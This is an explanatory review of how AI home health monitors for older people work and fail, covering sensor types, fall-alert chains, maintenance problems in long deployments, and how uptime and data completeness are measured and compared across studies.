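# Testing AI health monitors in the homes of older people

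## What does a home monitoring system consist of, and what counts as working?

AI health monitors use sensors and software to monitor older people at home, often people who live alone, and to warn a relative, a carer or a staffed monitoring centre when something seems wrong. Some detect emergencies, especially falls. Others track sleeping, cooking and washing over months, because slow changes in habit can point to illness. The sensor may be a motion detector on a wall, a mat under the mattress, a watch or a small radar. The software is usually a machine-learning model, a program that learns from recorded examples how to tell one kind of event from another. Developers test most of these systems in laboratories. Homes are more difficult settings because residents unplug things, relatives move the furniture, batteries run down and the broadband drops.

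Much of the case for automatic detection comes from what happens after a fall. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people aged over 90, mostly in Cambridge, for a year and recorded 265 falls. The person was alone in 82 per cent of them. Of the 66 people who fell, 53 could not get up unaided on at least one occasion and 20 lay on the floor for an hour or more, which was associated with serious injury and hospital admission. Almost all of them had a call alarm, but it went unused in 113 of the 141 falls in which the person was alone, could not get up and had an alarm available. Some had left the pendant on a chair or by the bed. Others wore it but chose not to press it, because they wanted to manage alone or feared being sent to hospital. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026), a paper on an emergency-support robot, cites another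 reason from earlier research: people do not want to burden others. A system that needs no button press avoids this problem but relies on a longer chain of devices.

### From the fall to the response

Suppose an 85-year-old woman who lives alone slips in her bathroom at three in the morning and cannot get up. Her monitoring system consists of a radar unit in the bathroom, a hub in the hall (a small computer that collects sensor data and passes it on), a broadband line, a model on a remote server and a contract with a telecare service, whose staff answer alarms and send help.

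A monitoring system can respond to a fall only if its sensor registers it. According to *Reliable Quasi-Static Post-Fall Floor-Occupancy Detection Using Low-Cost Millimetre-Wave Radar* (2026), stray reflections and partial obstructions can weaken or distort the radar signal from someone lying on the floor. Cameras can also miss falls. For *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, Junca and Junca (2026) ran a thermal camera in an occupied bedroom. They staged 17 falls while the camera stood low behind the bed, and all 17 ended out of its view. The camera also paused to recalibrate about 28 times an hour, for 1.8 seconds each time. These pauses took up only 1.4 per cent of the time, but a single pause can cover the entire descent in a fall, which lasts roughly 0.3 to 0.5 seconds according to Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) in *Robust Cross-Domain WiFi Fall Detection via Physics-Driven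 Attention-Enhanced Transformers*.

Many systems then filter what they record to save money and computing. In Junca and Junca's prototype, a simple rule cuts a short clip for the model only when it detects a sudden sound together with movement, or a large movement alone. A quiet, slow collapse in a room that is already busy does not trigger it. The rule produced no clip for two of the 17 hidden falls.

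The reading next travels to the hub over Wi-Fi or a low-power radio standard such as ZigBee. A thick wall or a flat battery can stop it from arriving. In SERENADE, a project that monitors people with mild cognitive impairment who live alone in the Milan area, technicians check each home's wireless coverage before they install anything (Civitarese, Fiori and colleagues, 2025, *The SERENADE project*). Participants have still switched off the hub by accident. A power cut also turns it off. One man in Fleming and Brayne's study pressed his pendant after a fall and got no answer because the electricity had failed the day before. He waited a couple of hours for his carer.

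If the model runs on a distant server, the alert also depends on the router, the internet connection and the company running the server. Junca and Junca sent their clips to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a commercial Google model that can interpret video. It normally answered in about nine seconds, but for part of the study it took between 50 and 170 seconds and often returned no answer. A model that is running can also be wrong. When the prompt included the instruction that a person who goes out of view has not fallen, the model recognised four of the nine staged falls that the camera could see, compared with all nine when the instruction was left out.

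When the prototype registers a fall, a loudspeaker asks the resident "Are you okay?" During one afternoon of tests, nobody could hear the question because the speaker was not ready.

The last part of a home monitoring system is the person who responds to its alerts. *Mr YZ* (Godfrey, 2025), a coroner's report from Berkshire, describes a 64-year-old man with Huntington's disease who activated his alarm cord at 02:20 while bleeding heavily from an open ankle fracture. His first words to the operator were unintelligible, but when questioned he indicated that he was all right. The operator logged an accidental call, and the man died before eight that morning. All the equipment had worked, and Godfrey found that the operator had followed the protocol. According to the industry body's reply, *Response from The Telecare Services Association* (TEC Services Association, 2025), the operator's company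 has since changed its script to two open questions and requires staff to confirm the caller's welfare before closing a call. An automated voice that accepts "I'm fine" as an answer could make the same mistake.

Help also takes time to arrive. *Fall incidents unraveled*, an analysis of 26 real falls recorded on video and involving three frail older people, found that staff took between two and 33 minutes to respond to an alarm call, with an average of eight. Compared with that wait, a delay of a few seconds in the model hardly matters, but a delay of several minutes would.

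### What each sensor can register

*Sensors in Support of Aging-in-Place*, a review chapter, separates ambient sensors, which are fixed in the home, from wearable ones. Ambient sensors are cheap, use little power and work without the resident doing anything, but their data are coarse and mix together everyone in the room, including visitors. A wearable records one person in great detail, but only while that person keeps it charged and wears it. A smartwatch that takes 50 readings a second produces over four million a day. In *Patient and public involvement in the co-design and assessment of unobtrusive sensing*, one member of the public recalled a mother who forgot to wear her fall-detection necklace, and another member of the public would not accept a camera in the bedroom.

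*Lessons Learned From the Integration of Ambient Assisted Living Technologies* describes a common layout of ambient sensors, with contact sensors on the fridge and front door, motion sensors in the kitchen, bedroom and toilet, and a mat under the mattress. These sensors show where a person is and roughly what she is doing, but not whether she is standing or lying on the floor, so developers use radar or thermal sensing to detect that.

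*Privacy-Preserving Ambient Sensing for Activities of Daily Living* (Mohammed, Bird and colleagues, 2026) compared a cheap radar with a 32-by-24-pixel thermal sensor, using one volunteer in a laboratory room furnished in six ways. The two sensors were about equally good at telling movement from stillness, with F1 scores of 0.88 for radar and 0.87 for thermal. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false detections. The thermal sensor was better at telling four postures and activities apart, scoring 0.78 against 0.61 for radar. Combining the two brought only modest gains. An experiment with one volunteer cannot show how well either sensor works for other people, but the radar's weaker result on posture fits its design, since it reports only a target's position and speed.

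Sources disagree about how well thermal sensors protect privacy. *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* warns that infrared images can identify people and what they are doing, while Junca and Junca recommend low-resolution thermal sensors because they hide faces, as do Mohammed and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from image resolution, and lowering the resolution reduces accuracy. When Junca and Junca reduced laboratory footage from 32 by 24 pixels to 8 by 6, the share of falls that the model recognised dropped from 69 to 34 per cent.

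| Sensor | What it registers | What it misses or confuses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion detector (passive infrared) | Movement of a warm body | A person who sits or lies still | Mohammed and colleagues |
| Door or drawer contact | Opening and closing | Who opened the door, and what happened next | *Lessons Learned From the Integration of Ambient Assisted Living Technologies* |
| Bed mat | Lying or sitting, movement, pulse and breathing in bed | Everything away from the bed | *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* |
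| Wearable | Acceleration, steps, pulse, a button press | Everything while it lies on a table or charger | *Sensors in Support of Aging-in-Place* |
| Radar | Presence and large movements, also in the dark | Fine posture; sometimes a still person on the floor | *Reliable Quasi-Static Post-Fall Floor-Occupancy Detection Using Low-Cost Millimetre-Wave Radar* |
| Wi-Fi signals | Changes in how radio waves bounce around a room as a body moves | Falls behind walls, which give weaker signals; the signal also varies with walls and furniture | Wang and colleagues |
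| Thermal sensor | A warm silhouette and its posture | People behind furniture; bodies in a hot or cluttered room | Mohammed and colleagues |
| Ordinary camera | The richest detail of all | Dark or hidden corners, and rooms where residents refuse it | Wang and colleagues |

Bathrooms are hard to monitor because few people want a camera there and people often take off their pendants to shower. *Edge-Efficient Two-Stream Multimodal Architecture for Non-Intrusive Bathroom Fall Detection* (2026) therefore combines radar with a floor vibration sensor, so that the vibration from a fall can support an uncertain radar signal.

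### Urgent alarms and slow tracking

The same motion detector can feed an urgent alarm or a slow record of someone's routine, but a fault affects these two uses very differently. An alarm is useful only in the minutes after the event. If someone falls at 3 a.m. while the connection is down, and the hub sends its stored data at 9 a.m., the system detects the fall six hours late.

Data on a person's routine do not need to be sent immediately. SERENADE's hub stores its readings in the home and uploads them once a night. The project plans to collect a year of data from each of 30 people, and doctors review the results before follow-up visits at six and twelve months. It sends no alerts about the patients' behaviour, since an alert might change the behaviour under study. Losing a day of data would remove about 0.3 per cent of one person's record.

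A broken alarm is also easy to overlook. The people in Fleming and Brayne's study, who were over 90, fell on average about 2.4 times a year, or once every five months. A detector in such a home could be out of order for several weeks, and there would usually be no fall in that time to reveal the fault.

Long gaps in the data do the most harm to routine tracking, particularly when a gap can be mistaken for a change in behaviour. SERENADE infers eating habits partly from a contact sensor on the fridge. If the sensor stops transmitting, the person appears to have stopped opening the fridge. One participant found the sleep-tracking mat under the mattress, could not remember what it was and unplugged it. Losing one night of sleep data would hardly matter, but losing a month could hide a change in sleep.

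### Robustness, uptime and fault tolerance

Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when the home, the people or the sensors differ from those used in development. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on AI risk, defines it as the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances". A robust fall detector still recognises a fall after the family moves the wardrobe or the resident starts using a walking frame.

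Uptime, or availability, is the share of time that the system can do its job. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard reference, defines it as "readiness for correct service". *Anoush Summers* (Buckett, 2024), a London coroner's report, describes the death of a frail woman of 77 who wore a wrist alarm. A carer service and a local council were both involved in her care. Someone reported the alarm broken on 6 January 2024, but nobody repaired or replaced it. She fell on the evening of 11 January or during that night. A carer found her at nine the next morning, still wearing the alarm, and she died of hypothermia two days later. Buckett concluded that the lack of a working alarm probably contributed to her death. Uptime has to cover the whole chain. If six links each work 99 per cent of the time and fail independently,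 all six work together only 94 per cent of the time, so the system is down for about three weeks a year.

Fault tolerance is the ability to keep working, perhaps at a reduced level, after a part has failed. Avižienis and colleagues call the reduced level a degraded mode. If the bathroom radar breaks, a contact on the bathroom door and a motion detector in the hall can still support a cruder rule, which triggers a warning when someone has not come out after half an hour. These warnings come later and include more false alarms.

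A system can do well on one measure, such as uptime, and badly on another, such as robustness. Junca and Junca trained a conventional classifier on staged laboratory falls, and it detected every fall by two performers whose recordings were not used in training. In the occupied bedroom, the same program raised 14.2 false alarms a day. It is small enough that it could run on the hub almost without interruption, so it could have excellent uptime despite its poor robustness. The Google model raised no false alarms in 76 hours of ordinary life in that room, so its false-alarm rate stayed low outside the laboratory, but it was sometimes unavailable because its server was slow. A system can also have high uptime without being fault-tolerant. An installation with one radar, one hub and one broadband line may run for a year without a break, then stop altogether when the router fails.

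### What laboratories are for

To score a monitoring system, testers need ground truth, an independent record of what happened to check the output against. They rarely have one in a home. *Sensors in Support of Aging-in-Place* notes that clinicians cannot observe people continuously and that people's own recollections are often wrong. *Home Health System Deployment Experience for Geriatric Care Remote Monitoring* (2026) describes a week-long deployment in a real home that yielded 30 minutes of video for labelling, about 0.3 per cent of the week. Even Junca and Junca, working in a room they controlled, found a session of staged falls missing from their records, and they noticed only because the model had flagged four of the falls. They also counted some of their own tests as ordinary living at first, and had to use the log of spoken check-ins to identify them.

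In a laboratory, testers know what happened because they arranged it. In the public dataset that Junca and Junca used, six adults each act out 15 kinds of fall five times, which gives about 450 falls. At the rate Fleming and Brayne observed, a hundred people over 90 would take more than a year to fall that many times. Junca and Junca still had to inspect all 90 recordings by eye to find the moment of each landing. They then checked the model's explanations against these times. In 99 per cent of the falls it recognised, the time it gave was within a second of the landing.

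Testers can also rerun a system on the same footage, changing one thing, such as the number of pixels or a sentence in the prompt, and attribute any difference in the result to that change, apart from the small variation between identical runs. For *P2MFDS* (2025), a bathroom fall detector, researchers built a replica bathroom measuring 2.5 by 1.1 metres, with tiled walls, a glass partition and a shower curtain, so that they could repeat falls under the same conditions. Any part of a complex system can fail, and a laboratory lets engineers test the parts one at a time.

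A living lab falls between a replica room and a private home. It consists of one or more furnished dwellings fitted with sensors, where people go about everyday activities in conditions close to those at home while researchers keep some control. *Home Health System Deployment Experience for Geriatric Care Remote Monitoring* reports a study that began in one such lab, a simulation suite, with four participants over seven days, before moving to real homes. In those homes, the researchers put a note beside the sensor to tell the resident what it was and ask her not to unplug it.

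## What breaks when sensors stay in people's homes for months?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Successful Residential Sensing Deployments* (Hnat, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2011) is the founding account of long deployments, though its project was not about old age. It describes several years of work at the University of Virginia, where the team put more than 1,200 sensors into over 20 homes to record how people used rooms, appliances, water and electricity. Deployments lasted from a week or two to 44 weeks. Running a single sensor in one home took almost no effort, but the work grew much faster than the team expected as they added sensors, weeks and homes.

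For four of the homes, they worked out what had failed over the seven months from January to the end of July 2011. They set a longest acceptable silence for each type of sensor, from a few seconds for an electricity meter to 36 hours for a motion detector, which sends nothing while nobody moves. Any longer silence counted as downtime. They then inferred the cause from which sensors had stopped together. If every device that relied on the broadband line went quiet at once, they blamed the internet. If one plug-in sensor stopped for a long time on its own, they assumed that someone had unplugged it. To compare failures they used sensor-days, the length of a failure in days multiplied by the number of sensors it silenced, so ten sensors down for three days make 30 sensor-days. Adding up their figures for the four homes gives these totals:

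| Cause | Sensor-days lost | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A whole group of sensors down | 9,780 | 53% |
| Hub down | 5,735 | 31% |
| Plug disconnected | 1,023 | 6% |
| Battery dead | 637 | 3% |
| Internet down | 535 | 3% |
| Weak radio link | 533 | 3% |
| Power cut | 110 | 1% |

More than four-fifths of the lost data was due to failures in parts that many sensors shared. These sensors were usually of one make and depended on the same radio receiver and the same program on the hub. When the hub or the router restarted, for instance after a power cut, the program sometimes failed to start again or could not find its receiver. Even a short power cut could therefore stop the sensors' data until somebody noticed.

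One failed hard drive, in a house with more than 200 devices, accounts for 5,590 of the 5,735 sensor-days in the hub row. Without that failure, hubs would have caused about 1 per cent of the loss. The method also cannot tell a broken sensor from an unplugged one, because neither sends data, and it misses sensors that report wrong values. One make of electricity meter repeated its last good reading when data was corrupted, which hid the problem. The table has no category for house moves or building work, so either would appear as a dead hub or a set of unplugged sensors.

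The team's main finding about upkeep was that maintenance grew more with the number of systems than with the number of sensors. They had bought ready-made products wherever they could, which left them with nearly a dozen systems, each with its own receiver, software and ways of failing. Each system failed only occasionally, but twelve systems that each fail once a quarter produce almost one failure a week.

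Reliability also depended on how closely the researchers watched the sensors. With over 500 sensors in half a dozen homes, they had only one day in several months without a sensor failure. They tried email alerts, which they came to ignore because so many were false, and then repeated emails, most of which ended up in spam filters. Projecting the critical alerts onto a wall of their laboratory finally worked. They stopped using the projection after 8 April, the deadline for their conference paper, and failures of whole sensor groups increased in all four homes. The equipment had not changed, so much of its earlier reliability must have come from prompt repair.

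### Hubs and internet connections

Equipment has improved since 2011. Recent kits for older people have around ten devices instead of hundreds, the hub is often a pocket-sized computer, and staff can check remotely whether it is online. But Civitarese and colleagues still report frequent sensor failures and network problems in SERENADE, the Milan project, which had 18 people under observation in 2025. They attribute these problems to their data-collection system, a prototype not yet engineered for large-scale use.

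The hub was also the weak point in a pilot with older people in the north-western United States. For *Use of an Internet-of-Things Smart Home System for Healthy Aging*, Choi, Thompson and Demiris (2020) recruited 37 people with an average age of 78 from six retirement communities. Each chose from door sensors, motion sensors, smart speakers and cameras, and kept them for two months. A netbook, a small cheap laptop, served as the hub for the door and motion sensors and had to run day and night. The researchers recorded 22 unscheduled maintenance visits. Eleven were to reboot a netbook, which sometimes froze because its memory had filled up, and eight were to restore an internet connection. One building changed its internet provider during the study, so every participant there at the time needed a visit.

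At least 19 of the 22 visits therefore concerned the hub or its connection, and at most three could have been for a faulty sensor. The 37 participants included four couples, so there were 33 homes, and the rate was about four unplanned visits per home per year. Choi and colleagues reported no major issues and concluded that such systems are feasible. That is fair for a two-month trial, but at the same rate a service with 100 homes would need about 400 unplanned visits a year. Better hubs would probably reduce that number, since netbooks with more memory caused less trouble in the second phase of the study.

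Choi and colleagues also had to turn away five interested people who had no internet at home, which a public service cannot easily do. *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* (2025) evaluates the use of home sensors by three English local authorities. Between August 2024 and April 2025, the evaluators interviewed 51 staff and others involved in running the services, three service users and 16 relatives or other unpaid carers. In a city given the pseudonym "Steelgate", which was running a pilot for about 60 people, over 60 per cent of users needed an internet connection, and the council had not allowed for this in the first phase. In rural parts of the other two areas, installers sometimes could not get a connection at all, and the service had to withdraw its offer. Thick walls in old cottages weakened the signal, and one installer described putting the router on a windowsill.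 Large houses might need two routers.

A trial that recruits only people with working broadband avoids these problems, so its results will look better than those a council can expect. One solution is to bypass the resident's broadband. Moon, Abdul Jabbar and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Early Cognitive Decline*, use a hub that sends data over the mobile network in SINEW, a long-running study in Singapore. Mobile connections also need upkeep. *Lessons Learned From the Integration of Ambient Assisted Living Technologies*, also from Singapore, reports that SIM cards had to be topped up.

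Residents can sometimes restart a frozen system themselves if they know what its parts are for. *Lessons Learned in Deploying Independent Living Technologies to Older Adults' Homes*, by Doyle, Bailey and colleagues, draws on work in over 200 homes, much of it with prototypes such as a home exercise system. The researchers found that people needed to understand what each part was for and how to restart it after a crash. They could not, for example, install a wireless router and tell people that they did not need to know what it was. However, a full explanation of how everything worked would have overwhelmed people.

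### Batteries, plugs and adhesive

In the Virginia homes, mains power was less reliable than batteries. Plug-in sensors lost an average of about 11 days each to disconnection over the seven months, while battery sensors lost fewer than five days each to flat batteries. In one house, the research equipment took up 34 of the 40 sockets, and people unplugged sensors to use laptops, hairdryers and vacuum cleaners. In another, a robotic vacuum cleaner kept pulling out the plugs.

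Plug-in sensors also needed more service visits. Over three months in two of the houses, the team made about two dozen visits for 40 plug-in sensors and three or four for more than 100 battery-powered ones. Batteries of the same age tend to run down at about the same time, so the researchers could replace them all when the first one failed, whereas plugs come out one at a time and each needs its own visit. Sockets are in less demand in an older person's home with ten devices, but the hub is normally plugged in, and if it goes offline, the other devices stop reporting.

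Replacing batteries in a single visit works only if someone knows when they are running low. In "Riverbourne", one of the English counties, staff could not see battery levels remotely, so the service visited every home every six months. In all three areas, relatives or other unpaid carers were shown how to change the batteries when the sensors were installed. Most said they felt confident doing this, though some still needed help.

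Sensors also come off the wall. Hnat and colleagues began with double-sided tape, which pulled off paint and plaster when removed. They switched to mounting putty, but nightly temperature changes slowly hardened it, and in one house with hundreds of sensors something eventually crashed to the floor every four to six hours. Adhesive strips designed to peel away cleanly solved the problem for them. In the English services, sensors were still falling off walls 14 years later. A fallen motion detector also has to be aimed correctly when it is put back, or it may no longer cover the chair or the doorway. A care worker in Riverbourne could put a sensor back up but did not know whether it was pointing in the right direction, and preferred to leave the job to the provider, who would test it.

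*Lessons Learned From the Integration of Ambient Assisted Living Technologies* describes a woman in a Singapore flat whose bed sensor dropped every time she cleaned under the bed. She did not know how to put it back. The cause was a trailing extension cable, and raising the cable off the floor fixed the problem. The installers had not considered that she would clean there.

### Residents, relatives and visitors

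Some interference is accidental. Some SERENADE participants removed smart plugs, which measure how much electricity an appliance uses. Hnat and colleagues traced a large share of their dislodged sensors to guests, cleaners and other non-residents, so training the resident would not have prevented those cases. A written note beside the device, like the one in *Home Health System Deployment Experience for Geriatric Care Remote Monitoring*, might warn cleaners as well as residents.

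Residents sometimes have good reason to interfere with the equipment, because it can be a nuisance. During a power cut, a backup power supply in one Virginia home began beeping incessantly at 5:30 a.m., and the residents disconnected every data-collection device in the house. The researchers lost several days of data, more than they would have lost without the backup. Early doorway sensors clicked constantly, so residents turned them off at night. The equipment added over 150 small lights to one house, and some residents complained that there was no point in turning out the lamps.

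People can also spoil the record without touching the equipment. In the Irish homes, pets, grandchildren and home help set off sensors that were supposed to follow the older person. In Singapore, one resident took her afternoon naps in a chair because she feared that the bed sensor would show her sleeping in the daytime and make her look unproductive, so her sleep record would have been wrong even if every device worked. Another participant suspected that the sensors were causing the pain in her legs and wanted them removed, until a nurse reassured her. Explaining the sensors to residents can reduce problems like these in a way that better hardware cannot.

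### Who does the upkeep

Staff and families in the English evaluation considered the sensors generally reliable, as long as someone maintained them and the connection held. Keeping them running takes a lot of unseen work. In "Eastvale", installers watch for sensors that have gone offline, call the family, and visit if nobody there can fix the problem. Relatives find and reconnect devices that someone has unplugged. Home care workers visit more often than anyone else in the service, so they are well placed to notice when a hub has stopped working, but they were usually not included when the sensors were installed. Some did not know what the devices were for, and others worried that the devices were there to check on care staff.

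The evaluation gives no count of faults or repair visits. The evaluators had planned to compare costs with benefits, but Eastvale's records of device, maintenance and monitoring costs were incomplete because the technology suppliers had not kept a full history of the equipment in each home. Staff chose which users and relatives the evaluators could approach, so families who had given up on the sensors may be missing from the interviews.

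In the Singapore flats, most residents lived alone and lacked the technical knowledge to detect or report a fault. Each centre that supported them had two staff members available, and they had no time for routine checks. The researchers recommend teaching staff and trusted neighbours a few simple signs of a malfunction, in addition to using automatic alerts. Staff sometimes skipped home visits when the app showed nothing unusual and the person was still coming to the centre. This makes an unnoticed fault more serious, because fewer people visit the flat and have a chance to discover it.

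Repair visits can contribute to a participant's withdrawal from a study. SERENADE's system alerts technicians when a hub or sensor drops out and sends them a daily report of missing data. The technicians try to fix faults remotely or by asking the resident or a carer to help, but they have often had to go to the home. One participant withdrew because the carer saw no clear benefit in continuing and found the frequent visits a burden. Hnat and colleagues disturbed their volunteers less by saving up repairs for a single visit, but faults lasted longer as a result. They usually repaired sensors in their own homes within days, while volunteers sometimes waited several weeks. Residents could report or fix faults for over a year, but sometimes took days or weeks to do so.

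SINEW is an attempt to plan for these problems. The study aims to recruit 200 people aged 65 or over and keep sensors in their homes for up to six years to look for early signs of dementia and frailty. By June 2025 it had enrolled 138. An online dashboard alerts engineers when a device fails, and a technician visits each home every three to four months to replace batteries, and whenever something breaks. For the full 200 homes, that means 600 to 800 routine visits a year, not counting repairs. The project also reimburses participants for the electricity the hub uses.

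Moon and colleagues worry that their kit is too complicated. The version for a person living alone has ten devices: the hub, three motion detectors, a door contact, a medicine box with a sensor, a bed mat, tags for keys and wallet, and a wristband. They warn that households unused to technology may struggle with it, and that many parts of it could fail over the years. They suggest offering three sizes of kit. The smallest would have only the hub, motion detectors and door contact. The middle one would add the tags and medicine box, and the largest would also include the bed mat and wristband. A household could move up or down a size depending on how well it coped.

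The smallest kit would halve the number of devices and cut the types from seven to three, which should reduce upkeep considerably if the Virginia finding about variety holds. It would also lose the direct measurements of sleep, medicine-taking and heart rate, which the researchers want for predicting decline. Some of those measurements are unreliable anyway. Moon and colleagues say the wristband is typically the weakest link, because it irritates the skin, needs charging and is easy to forget. They propose a target of ten hours' wear a day on at least 70 per cent of days. Many people move their pills into weekly organisers, so the medicine box would record doses as missed when the person had taken them. SINEW's published plan contains no fault counts, so it cannot yet show whether a visit every three or four months is enough.

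### Which failures a laboratory cannot produce

Laboratory tests could have caught some of these faults. A netbook that runs out of memory in a retirement flat would also run out on a workbench if left on long enough. In a controlled test, Hnat and colleagues found that their cheapest motion detectors interfered with one another's signals, and with as few as four in range, only about a fifth of the messages arrived. Testers can also unplug a device or switch off a router to see how a system responds.

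Researchers cannot learn from laboratory tests how often residents will unplug or avoid sensors, because nobody in a laboratory needs a sensor's socket for a hairdryer or naps in a chair to avoid being judged. Researchers also choose and equip the laboratory, usually with good internet access. SERENADE's technicians found that almost every home needed a different installation, and the shape of one front door left no room for a contact sensor.

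Many faults also take time to develop. Batteries last for months, putty hardens over many nights, and carers gradually lose patience with technicians. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026), a paper on care robots, similarly notes that long deployments reveal reliability gaps and maintenance burdens that short trials rarely expose. It advises teams to log every error from the start, including network drops and recovery times. Recovery is likely to be quick in a laboratory because an engineer is nearby.

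The researchers' presence can change the readings. When Hnat and colleagues installed more than 60 motion detectors in one house, so many people were working there that all the detectors transmitted constantly and their signals collided. The problem disappeared when the team left. Ultrasonic sensors above the doorways measured people's height accurately while the house was full, but became very noisy once most of the people had gone, because there were fewer bodies to absorb the echoes. The team now recommends testing a system in the laboratory, again on the day of installation, and once more immediately after the installers have left.

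## How is uptime measured, and how high has it been?

Engineers usually measure uptime as availability, which they calculate from two averages:

availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean time to repair)

In this formula, the time between failures is how long a device runs before it breaks, and the time to repair is how long it then takes to get it working again. A bed mat that runs for 95 days and is then out of order for five has an availability of 95 per cent.

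The time to repair includes the time until someone notices the fault and the time it takes to fix it. With home sensors, noticing a fault can easily take longer than fixing it, because a dead motion detector looks like a working one. Automatic alerts, like those Civitarese and colleagues use in SERENADE, help people notice faults sooner, but they don't shorten the technician's trip to the home.

Availability measures how much time a system loses, but not how the losses are spread. *SensorW* (2026), a paper on a smartwatch app for collecting research data, reports the gaps in seven research staff members' data, counting only those longer than 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes). One person had ten gaps in 24 days and another had two in 18 days. The gaps added up to about two days for each person, so availability was almost the same, at 91 and 90 per cent. For a fall alarm, the two records are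 about equally bad, because a fall at a random moment is about as likely to happen during a gap in either. For tracking routine, the ten short gaps can be worse, because they can spoil parts of ten days, while the two longer ones spoil only a few days.

### How maintenance gaps add up

Suppose a motion detector fails without warning on average once in every 730 days of use, and a technician checks the home once a quarter. Because a fault can occur at any point between visits, it lasts about 45 days on average before anyone finds it. The detector's availability is therefore 730 ÷ 775, or 94 per cent. Now suppose the detector sends a heartbeat, a regular signal that shows it is still connected, and a technician comes within five days of the signal stopping. Availability rises to 730 ÷ 735, or 99 per cent, although the detector fails just as often.

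The difference grows when a system needs several sensors at once, because their availabilities multiply. If six such detectors fail independently, all six work at the same time about 70 per cent of the time with quarterly visits, and about 96 per cent with heartbeats and five-day repairs. At least one is out of action for about 110 days a year in the first case and 15 in the second. With a visit every six months, as in "Riverbourne", all six would work about half the time.

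More reliable sensors are a slow way to close this gap. With quarterly visits alone, the wait for repair is nine times as long, so each detector would have to run for about 18 years between failures, instead of two, to reach 96 per cent uptime.

### What a spare sensor changes

Another option is to put two detectors in each room, so that the room is unmonitored only when both have failed. If each detector has an availability of A, the pair has an availability of 1 − (1 − A)². With quarterly visits, each detector is out of action about 6 per cent of the time, and both are out of action about 0.3 per cent of the time. Six rooms with a pair in each would all be covered 98 per cent of the time, slightly more than with six single detectors that have heartbeats.

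The real figure would be a little lower, about 97 per cent, because both detectors are checked on the same visit, so both are more likely to have failed shortly before the next one. Using pairs also doubles the number of failures, from three a year to six, and each failure still needs a repair. A dead detector is even harder to notice when the other one is still reporting movement in the room. If nobody checked the pairs, they would eventually fail one after the other.

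Spare detectors don't prevent data loss when a part they share fails. If a detector and its spare both send their readings through a hub that works 95 per cent of the time, the home in this example has full coverage only about 92 per cent of the time. Shared parts caused most of the data loss in the Virginia homes, so extra sensors of the same kind would have recovered little.

### The uptime of a sensor, a home and a service

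A supplier can describe the same installation with very different figures. In a service with 100 homes, each with six detectors that have an availability of 94 per cent, about 565 of the 600 detectors are working on an average day. The supplier can truthfully report that 94 per cent of its sensors are online, yet about 30 of the homes have at least one detector that isn't working. The useful figure for a family is the availability of the whole system in their own home, including the hub and the connection.

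Home-level figures depend heavily on the hub. A home with four unplanned visits a year, the rate Choi and colleagues recorded, would be down for 20 days a year if each problem lasted five days. Its availability would be 94.5 per cent, even if every sensor worked perfectly.

The uptime of a whole service also depends on its central server and its staff. A server that is available 99.9 per cent of the time is down for about nine hours a year. That is little downtime for any one home, but all 100 homes lose their alarms at the same time.

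### Figures from homes

To calculate availability, a team has to record when each fault began and ended, but most of the figures from real homes measure data completeness instead:

data completeness = data received ÷ data expected

Uptime and data completeness can differ widely. A working bed mat collects no sleep data while its owner is on holiday, and a faulty sensor that sends meaningless readings on schedule has a completeness of 100 per cent.

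Au-Yeung, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility of Deploying Home-Based Digital Technology, Environmental Sensors, and Web-Based Surveys*, monitored nine people in Oregon for a mean of 219 days to look for links between sensor data and apathy, depression or anxiety. The participants' average age was 76, and four had mild cognitive impairment or early Alzheimer's disease. The researchers counted the days on which each type of device delivered data. Motion and contact sensors did so on 89.5 per cent of days, electronic pillboxes on 75.3 per cent, activity watches on 74.9 per cent and bed mats on 71.7 per cent. Most outages occurred when a hub went offline and needed a restart. The motion and contact sensors delivered data every day in three homes, but on only 72 per cent of days in the worst one.

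These averages count a refused device as delivering no data. Two participants did not wear the watch, one because it was uncomfortable and one because he preferred his own. Among the seven who wore it, the watch delivered data on 93 per cent of days. It therefore ranks third of the four types of device with refusals included and first without them. A council deciding what to buy needs the lower figure, since some of its clients will refuse too, while an engineer assessing how well the watch works needs the higher one.

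Complete data can still be wrong. In the same study, an air-quality sensor in one home delivered data on 99 per cent of days, but from the start of 2023 its readings for fine particles dropped to almost zero. Au-Yeung and colleagues suspect that it had stopped working properly.

*IoT-Based Home Monitoring* (Mora, Grossi and colleagues, 2019) used a stricter test, which counted a sensor's day as uptime only if it missed no transmissions. The study installed 80 battery-powered sensors in the homes of 18 older people recovering from a stroke in the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna. The sensors connected to the home's Wi-Fi without a hub and sent their stored readings once an hour to save power. Of 8,970 sensor-days, 8,231 (91.7 per cent) met the test.

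A missed transmission did not necessarily mean lost data, because the sensor kept its readings and sent them later. Mora and colleagues assumed that a sensor could store about one day of data, which they considered cautious, and found only 17 gaps longer than that. They reported this as 0.19 per cent, but that figure is the number of gaps divided by the number of sensor-days, not the share of days lost. If each gap had lasted ten days, the loss would have been 1.9 per cent of sensor-days. There was about one such gap for every 530 sensor-days, so a home with four or five sensors might have one every four months.

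Few of the sensors' batteries had run out yet. Each sensor had been running for an average of 112 days, and the team's accelerated tests suggested that batteries would last more than six months. The hourly schedule suits the study's purpose of tracking sleep and toilet use, but it would not suit a fall alarm.

Figures from dementia care vary even more. In *Implementation Outcomes for Agitation Detection Technologies in People with Dementia*, Farina, Smith and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 papers on systems that try to detect agitation. Half of the papers had ten participants or fewer. In one, a radio-wave sensor tracked the movements of one person in a care home for 70 days and transmitted 96.2 per cent of the data it collected, losing the rest to Wi-Fi outages. Among systems that combined several kinds of sensor, missing data ranged from 2 to 52 per cent, and in one study the wearable collected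 between 60 and 90 per cent of the data expected. Farina and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how much missing data would be acceptable if care came to depend on these systems.

### Recent figures and why they cannot be ranked

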